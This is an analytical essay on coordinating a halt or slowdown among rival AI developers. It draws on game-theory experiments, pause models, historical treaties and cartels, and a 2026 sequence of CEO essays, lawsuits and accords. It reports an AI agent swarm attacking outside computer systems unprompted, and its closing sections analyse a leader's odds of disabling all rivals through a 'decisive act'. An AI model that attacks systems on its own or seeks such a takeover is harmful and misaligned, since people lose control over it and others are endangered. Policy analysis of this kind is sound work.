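Larger groups are harder to coordinate because each player must be more confident in every partner. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. The player must therefore be at least 50% confident in a single partner, 79% confident in each of three, or 95% confident in each of fourteen. By this measure, a year's halt is much harder to organise in the crowded world, where each participant has three partners, than in the sparse one, where each has one.

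*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) argues that coordination failures like these are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. It surveys experiments in which people coordinated better when the best outcome paid more, when they played more rounds, or when a high choice cost less. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the lowest in the group, even large groups soon settled on 7, but their choices fell again once the penalty returned. The equivalent penalty for an AI developer is the ground it loses by stopping when another developer doesn't, and monthly stages would keep that loss small.

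Talking helps, but in the studies Weber cites, large groups had difficulty coordinating even when they could communicate. Developers also face a temptation that the players in these experiments did not, because a developer that carries on while its rivals stop may win the race. No player could gain by choosing 1 while the others chose 7.

Weber found that adding members gradually was a partial remedy. All five groups that started with twelve people fell to a lowest choice of 1. Nine other groups started as pairs and grew to twelve, usually one person at a time, and each newcomer could see the group's earlier results. Three of the nine kept the lowest choice at 7 as they grew, while three had fallen to 1 by the time they reached full size. In three more groups, newcomers couldn't see the earlier results, and all three fell to 1.

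This favours starting a halt with the leader and the runner-up and then adding others. But Weber's groups had no rival catching up with them while they grew. In the crowded world, the first two developers would have four months to recruit the next two before one of them reached the frontier.

Players can also do well in large groups if they can choose their partners. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016) reports that the benefit of this choice held up as groups grew. In an earlier version, the economist Arno Riedl and co-authors explain that players who chose high numbers excluded those who chose low numbers, and the excluded players then learned to choose high numbers too. Average welfare was 40 to 60 percent higher than in games without this choice. An excluded player's number no longer affected the others, whereas a holdout that builds dangerous AI can harm everyone, including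 developers that refuse to deal with it. Excluding the holdout from chip purchases would help mainly by lowering r.

### "If we stop, someone else will"

People who build AI they consider dangerous often say that someone else would build it anyway. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence because he believes this, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

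The claim becomes more convincing as a prediction when there are more rivals. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one carries on is 20% with one rival, 49% with three, 74% with six and 99% with twenty.

The developers that carry on don't have to be reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Suppose each developer honestly estimates how safe its next system is, with normally distributed random errors. The more optimistic of two developers will overestimate safety by 0.56 standard deviations on average. For the most optimistic of four developers, the average is 1.03, and for the most optimistic of twenty it is 1.87.

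But little follows from the claim about what stopping would achieve. A leader with a three-month lead can delay the frontier by three months by stopping alone, whether it has one rival or twenty, as long as the halt doesn't change the rivals' pace. It can use the time for safety work even if another developer eventually moves ahead. A developer that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the frontier at all by stopping alone, even if it has only one rival. So having more rivals makes it more certain that someone will go on, but doesn't change how long a delay one developer can cause by stopping alone.

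The argument also fails when several developers use it at once. In the crowded world, if three of the four leading developers have stopped, the fourth decides whether the delay is a full year. Its refusal would cut the delay by 12 months if it is the leader, and by 9, 8 or 7 months if it is second, third or fourth. Each of the four can truthfully say that it would achieve little by stopping alone, but if they all carry on for that reason, they lose a year of delay.

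A developer can avoid the risk of stopping alone by offering to stop if the others do. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a pause took this form, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to verification, and both American and Chinese participation would be essential.

Governments use the same argument about one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if a rival such as China isn't planning to build artificial general intelligence quickly, there is no urgent need to race it. And if the rival is racing, it may be doing so because of what it expects America to do, so its plans may not be fixed.

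*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. The case for racing requires superintelligence to give its owner a sudden and decisive military advantage, because if capabilities grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. But a more decisive advantage would also give rivals stronger reasons to race or to sabotage the leader. This weakens the case that carrying on is safe, though it doesn't show that halting alone is wise.

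### When stopping serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, both states face a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control, a figure based on surveys of researchers, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe harms each state by C. W is therefore the winner's advantage, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be.

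Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)q/(1 − s) − 1

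and prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

When two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both race if C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. In between, each wants to pause only if the other will, so the result depends on trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

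A gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, it pauses whatever its rival does once C reaches 1.4, but the follower races against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players, but they leave that case to future work. Extending their formulas to n equal states means replacing q with 1 − 1/n, each state's chance of losing.

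| Equal states (n) | C needed to pause if all others pause | C needed to pause if all others race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 17.7 |

The expectation holds, but most of the increase comes with the first few additional states. The threshold for pausing when everyone else does never goes above 4.2, however many states there are. A government that considers losing control ten times as bad as winning is good would join a general pause of any size. But with three or more states, it would no longer pause if all the others raced.

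The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't show how long a moratorium would last. A state that pauses in the model can still win, so its "pause" is closer to racing as carefully as possible than to stopping. Roussel and colleagues also offer only indirect evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. They rely mainly on open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025, none of which measures how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory.

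### A draft agreement built around two states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. They have drafted an agreement for a halt that could last decades. To simplify bargaining, it would start with only two parties, the United States and China. They would be the first members of an executive council that would decide by consensus and could later admit others. Each country would bind the developers in its own territory, and the coalition would then try to bring in as many other countries as possible.

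Applying the delay rule, Scher and colleagues write that an American halt might give six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably give a couple of years. The delays are shorter under the December 2026 profile. The first halt would give about three months, until Moonshot caught up, and the second perhaps six to twelve months, until Mistral did. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so either halt might postpone the danger by more or less than these estimates.

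The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

These limits would not stay effective for long without restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many operations as the cap would allow, but at that rate a legal training run could match the model after about 19 months. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances general AI capabilities, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. This would be one of its most intrusive provisions and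 one of the hardest to verify, because it requires checking what researchers are working on as well as where the chips are.

States that stay out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Members would have to help with reasonable measures like these, or at least not impede them. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to join because of pressure from the two largest AI powers and the benefits of membership.

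The agreement depends on slowing outsiders a great deal, because every developer's lag is much shorter than the proposed halt. If the closest outsider were two years behind, a twenty-year halt would require slowing it to a tenth of its current pace. Export controls might do that to a country that has to buy its chips abroad, but they would be much less effective against one that could make its own.

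## What past limits and the 2026 slowdown calls show about numbers

Rivals have often agreed to limit something they were competing to build or sell, so we can compare the theory with some experience. The cases below differ in how many parties could have broken the limit and how many accepted it. They are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to isolate the effect of the number of parties, but they show several ways one more party can matter.

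| Limit | Able to break it | Bound by it | What outsiders did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36 | 5 navies | 5 | Germany, under separate limits, built small battleships | Battleship limits lasted until 1936, but cruisers multiplied |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | 3 states, 4 from 1960 | 3 | France tested four times | Ended after almost three years |
| Partial test ban, from 1963 | 4 states, 5 from 1964 | 3 | France and China tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 | The three moved their tests underground |
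| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | A few large producers, many potential ones | 24 states and the European Community at signing, later every state | China and India joined in 1991 and 1992 | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Vitamin C cartel, 1991–95 | 4 firms and several Chinese producers | 4 | Chinese producers expanded | Collapsed |

### Five navies

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. These five were practically the only countries able to build a modern battle fleet. The Treaty of Versailles already restricted Germany, and the Soviet navy was in ruins.

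The five agreed on unequal shares partly because the shares roughly matched the fleets they already had. The Americans also had the unusual advantage of reading Japan's coded telegrams, so they knew that Tokyo, which was asking for 70 percent of the American tonnage, would settle for 60. Compliance was easy to check because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. All five governments also wanted to spend less after the First World War.

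The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the five competed in cruisers instead. France and Italy stayed away from talks on limiting cruisers in 1927, and the other three failed to agree. The three reached agreement in 1930, but France would not accept Italy as an equal, and neither country took on the new limits. Only three of the five countries that had accepted a limit on battleships therefore accepted limits on all the main types of warship. Those three also added an "escalator clause", which let any of them exceed its limit if shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement threatened its security.

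Germany showed that an outsider can disturb a treaty's members without catching up with them. In 1929 it began building *Deutschland*, a small battleship designed to fit the Versailles limits. France answered with the larger *Dunkerque* in 1932, and Italy began two full-size battleships in 1934. But Japan, a member, ended the treaty. Its government no longer accepted a smaller share, so it gave notice in December 1934 and was free to build as it liked from 1937. A treaty among only the three largest navies would probably have ended the same way.

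### Three nuclear powers, then a fourth

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September, and the United States resumed two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests before the end of the year.

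France was not a near-peer. It tested its first atomic bomb 15 years after the United States and had no hydrogen bomb until 1968. By the delay rule, the other three could have left it out of a halt of several years. Yet the Soviet government treated French tests as a gain for the whole Western alliance, and in the spring of 1961 its negotiators warned that those tests might force the Soviet Union to resume its own. This was probably more a pretext than a cause. The Soviet military had new weapons to try, a crisis over Berlin was growing, and President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to test again. Still, a holdout far behind the leaders gave a member that wanted to leave the halt a public reason to do so.

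The same three states signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but those are harder to detect, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. Three parties were few enough to agree on a ban they could all check from a distance, but not on one that required access to each other's territory. None of the three has since tested in the atmosphere, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

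More than 100 other states joined. France and China refused, and China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing. The treaty survived their tests, perhaps because the three original members could keep improving their weapons through underground testing and so lost little by complying.

### Few producers, many countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to freeze consumption and then halve it by the late 1990s, and later agreed to phase CFCs out completely. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont's decision in 1988 to stop making them changed the whole industry's position.

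The number of countries was much larger, and the negotiators used several methods that economists recommend for large groups. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then stopped trading in CFCs with nonmembers, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. China and India, which used few CFCs but could have built many factories, joined after richer members set up a fund to pay for the change. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if those two countries joined.

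All this might not have worked for a product that members badly wanted to keep. American officials estimated that even if other countries did nothing, cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to benefit the United States far more than it cost. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. No country could gain a decisive advantage over the others by making more refrigerant, whereas many people expect such an advantage from being first to build advanced AI.

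Cheating also took years to detect. In 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly. The delay of five or six years did little harm to an agreement meant to last for generations, but it would be far too long for an agreement among AI developers whose capabilities are only a few months apart.

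### What cartels show about number

Cartels are the only one of these cases with enough examples for statistics. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed several decades of studies. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and others survived for more than ten.

Studies of cartels have found no simple relationship between the number of firms and a cartel's success. Some associate fewer firms with longer-lived cartels, while others find no such effect. Large cartels often relied on a trade association, which could collect sales figures and organise meetings. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer (1977) examined 606 American price-fixing cases and found a median of eight firms, well above the two or three that can cooperate without talking in laboratory markets.

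Most of the cartels in this data are ones that prosecutors caught. A group of three firms may leave less evidence than a group of fifteen, or may keep prices high without any explicit agreement. If so, small cartels are missing from the data, and large ones look more typical than they are. The real relationship between the number of firms and a cartel's success could therefore be strong even if it looks weak in this data.

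Levenstein and Suslow also found that entry by new firms and disagreement over how to adapt to changed conditions broke up cartels more often than cheating did. Four companies, Roche, BASF, Merck and Takeda, were few enough to run a cartel that fixed the price of vitamin C from 1991, but they could not stop outsiders from catching up. By 1995 Chinese producers had taken so much of the market that the cartel was no longer worth keeping.

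### From an employees' letter to four chief executives

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. It argued for coordination because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved. The letter was probably easier to sign because it asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

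Amodei went further on 12 September. In his first essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking it to. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

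In the first of Amodei's three steps, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second step was an agreement among companies in democracies, and the third was an agreement with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

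Three other AI leaders quickly supported Amodei, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown.

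The nine hours overstate how fast rivals can agree. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), so at least three of the four had been talking before the essay came out. The four also publicly endorsed only a direction. None named a rate of progress, a date or a penalty, which are the terms that make bargaining hard.

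Amodei did name an upper limit on what the second step could achieve. As Berkowitz quotes him, slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. This is the delay rule applied to a slowdown instead of a halt. Suppose the participants cut their pace to a fraction p of what it was, and an outsider L months behind continues at the old pace. The gap closes at a rate of 1 − p, so the outsider catches up after

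L/(1 − p) months

In that time the participants make pL/(1 − p) months of progress instead of L/(1 − p), so they lose exactly L months, whatever the value of p. With an outsider three months behind, they could go at half speed for six months or at three-quarters speed for a year, and either way they would lose three months of progress.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's second essay, which put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With that lead, the second step could delay critical capabilities by at most a year. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The longer delay would require the third step or some way to slow the Chinese companies. In the December 2026 profile, Moonshot is 3.1 months behind, so even a six-month delay would require one or the other.

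### The fifth company

Mark Zuckerberg declined for Meta within days. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace needed to train its models safely, and can do so on its own. He said companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security reasons without first asking others to do the same. He also suggested a different restraint: companies would use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement.

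Zuckerberg rejected coordination, not caution. If he is right that each company bears the consequences of its own mistakes, the number of developers hardly matters, because each will choose a safe pace whatever the others do. His premise is reasonable for harms that customers or courts can hold one company responsible for, but less so for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. In his November essay, Amodei argued that liability should stay in place but could not ensure safety alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed because the incentives are not aligned.

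Meta's refusal probably made little difference to how long a delay was possible, since Moonshot was also outside the plan and at least about as close to the frontier as Meta. The refusal may have mattered more as an example to others. It also put the company at odds with Meta AI's chief scientist and one of its vice presidents for AI research, who had both signed the employees' letter in July.

### Four companies in court

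On 18 September, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paid subscribers. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

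As Stan explains, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what the executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without waiting for it as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

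In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not defend such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An even closer precedent is from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled. That slowdown harmed the public, which is why agreements between rivals to improve a product more slowly are legally suspect.

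But the companies have defences. Section 1 covers agreements, and four similar statements in favour of an idea may not amount to one, particularly when no one has promised to do anything specific. Rivals may also jointly ask the government to regulate them, which American courts protect as petitioning. A company that slows down on its own breaks no rule. The legal risk therefore rises most when a second company joins the first in slowing down, and adding a third or a tenth changes it much less.

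According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request a ruse and offer a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

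An antitrust exemption might not need a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as the government did for medical supplies in 2020. An AI slowdown might not qualify, since Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence. An exemption would only permit an agreement, and the parties would still have to settle its terms and keep to them.

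### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September, Meta joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino lists four layers of oversight in the accord. During training and after release, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty and doesn't limit the pace of development.

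The two-page accord was open to opposite interpretations. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, as Basu reports. Meta could sign without contradicting Zuckerberg because each company would check its own work. A president's invitation surely also helped widen the membership, but the wider membership came with weaker content, much as it did with cruisers and battleships in the 1920s.

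At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, this promise to halt under certain conditions is stronger than anything in the White House accord. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it, so all 16 could sign without having to agree on where to stop.

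| Commitment | Companies | What they promised | Delay it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at launch | To set their own risk thresholds and stay below them | None unless a company finds its own threshold crossed |
| Public support for pacing, 12 September 2026 | 4 | Nothing specific | None |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | 6 | Controls, audits and board oversight | None |
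| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | 1 | To postpone training its next model, among other steps | At least six weeks |

### What Anthropic held back

The only fixed delay came from a company acting alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it was moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will be delayed further if the company is not satisfied by then. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

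Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones. More than 100 people are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and dozens had already moved.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the six-week delay with a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A complete stop of six weeks would have used up Anthropic's whole lead of about a month, but Anthropic can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one stage and would use the time and computing power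 for the next, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter thought that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice. Outsiders can't yet settle this, though the embedded evaluators might be able to.

Before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The November steps are consistent with that view if their purpose is to set an example. Amodei argues that rivals copy responsible practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers, and that the leader has the most influence of this kind. Mowshowitz objects that a company that races to the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

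Amodei asked Congress to do the rest through a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and regulate the overall pace of frontier development. States could set stricter rules. The law would bind Meta as well as the four companies that had supported him in September.

### Why no common limit followed

Two facts suggest that the number of companies was the obstacle. A fifth company refused at once, and all five signed together only when pace was no longer part of the deal. But if number had been the main obstacle, a smaller group should have done better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had worked together for weeks before 12 September, yet Amodei's November essay announces steps by Anthropic alone. All three also released stronger models that autumn, though they may have finished most of the work on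 these before September, so the releases are weak evidence about their intentions. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement (as Constantin notes), which is the process Amodei wanted to slow down.

Antitrust law explains some of this pattern better. It would lead companies to act alone, ask for legislation and meet under government supervision, and they did all three. It can't be the whole explanation, because Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption to work on safety, and each company was free to slow down by itself. Sacks made this point on the first day, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's delay 11 weeks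 later is a partial answer to him.

Others doubt Anthropic's motives for proposing the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with it in November, less than two weeks before announcing its delay, while OpenAI postponed its own share sale.

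Karpf's reading explains why Anthropic would propose a common limit and why Meta, which was further behind, would refuse. It explains less well why SpaceXAI, which was about as far behind as Meta, supported the proposal. Berkowitz suggests that companies may have supported a mild slowdown to avoid harsher rules, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. That motive is also commercial, but it is defensive and would apply to all of them. Karpf's practical objection holds whatever the motive. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, get results because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a company can stop cooperating with evaluators it invited.

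Competition with China limited every version of the plan. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that nobody in China was having a similar moment, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, between Amodei's two essays. The governments made somewhat more progress. Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is easy to agree on because neither side has to slow down.

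American companies are partly responsible for how strong this constraint is at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that they promoted the idea of a race with China because it served them. It cites a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought after Trump's inauguration to tell him that America "Must Win the AI War". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes a similar but more careful case that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. A government that has accepted this argument will be hard to persuade to slow its own companies down. But the constraint would exist without the advertising, since Moonshot was close behind.

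## Decisive acts when there are several rivals

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to slow down might try a decisive act, which would leave all of them unable to build dangerous AI.

The lead determines how long the leader can work on a decisive act before the first rival can respond. If rivals keep their present pace, a two-month act would end before any of them reached the leader's starting level in either the sparse world (lags of 0, 3 and 12 months) or the crowded one (0, 3, 4, 5 and 12). During a six-month act, one rival would reach that level in the sparse world and three would in the crowded one.

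The more rivals there are, the more developers the leader has to stop or persuade, and the more can resist. Even distant developers count, because one that is a year behind can't counter the leader for a year but may still build dangerous AI eventually if the leader leaves it alone.

### Stopping every rival

If the leader has a 90% chance of stopping each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all n rivals is 0.9ⁿ.

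| Developers | Rivals to stop | Chance of stopping all | Chance needed against each rival for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 81% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 66% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 39% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 19 | 14% | 99.4% |

With the same three-month lead, the leader's chance of success is 81% in the sparse world, 66% in the crowded one, and 39% with the ten developers of the December 2026 profile. The chance rises if some rivals agree to stop. If two of the four rivals in the crowded world did so, it would be 81%, as in the sparse world.

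If the leader misses one rival, the time it gains depends on which one. If the leader of the crowded world misses only the developer in last place, a year passes before anyone else reaches the leader's present level. If it misses the runner-up, it gains no time, because that developer was already only three months behind. The remaining rival will also have seen the leader attack everyone else, and will probably speed up or retaliate.

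The possibility of retaliation raises the stakes as well as the odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays in a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the adversary, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

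The formula is for one adversary, but with several, π becomes the chance of disarming them all. If I is negligible and the chance against each is 90%, the prize has to be worth 11% of D with one adversary, 23% with two, 52% with four and 640% with nineteen. (This assumes that retaliation by one survivor does as much damage as retaliation by several, so it understates the effect of number.)

### If one method works on all of them

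These figures assume a separate attempt against each rival. If a single method works on either all of them or none, the chance of success is 90% whether there is one rival or nineteen.

If the leader is far enough ahead, ten more weak rivals make little difference. This is roughly the situation that people who expect a very large gap in capability have in mind. *Strategic Preemption* argues that the nuclear comparison fails for artificial general intelligence because the first developer to reach it would dominate the second in every domain and leave it no credible way to retaliate. That is the purest form of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

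*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a short US lead could turn into such a gap if progress compounds. Suppose a developer's research becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. A leader three months ahead would then make as much progress as it used to make in 30 months before the runner-up reached that level. This 30-month gap would be the same in the sparse world and the crowded one. With the one-month lead of December 2026, it would be 10 months.

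*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that a single AI system would become dominant. Organisations usually become harder to run as they grow, which gives smaller competitors a chance. Bostrom argues that an AI system could avoid much of this because all its parts can share the same goals. The paper replies that the system would still have to move information between its parts, which gets harder as it grows. This is a reason to expect the leader's growth to slow somewhat, but it doesn't show that the slowdown would come soon enough to help a rival three months behind.

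Even a little independence between rivals can make stopping all of them much harder than stopping one. If a method has a 95% chance of being sound and, when sound, an independent 94.7% chance of stopping each rival, its overall chance of stopping a given rival is 90%. Its chance of stopping all four rivals in the crowded world is 77%, and its chance of stopping nineteen is 34%. A common method therefore helps most when the rivals are alike. Developers in different countries, with different suppliers and governments behind them, are less likely to share one weakness.

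The leader may also be unaware of some rivals. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an actor that has found one other actor and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing who else exists. The problem is based on the "Dark Forest", a science fiction idea that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam measures each choice by how long the actor can expect to survive.

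In one of Dam's examples, the actor knows that the other will attack in every later round. If nobody else exists, striking first gives it 2.63 expected rounds out of three, against 1.91 for doing nothing. If an unseen third party might step in, striking is sure to remain the better choice only while the chance of that is at most 44.5%. This limit falls to 39.8% if the actor looks six later rounds ahead, and to 3.9% if it looks two hundred ahead.

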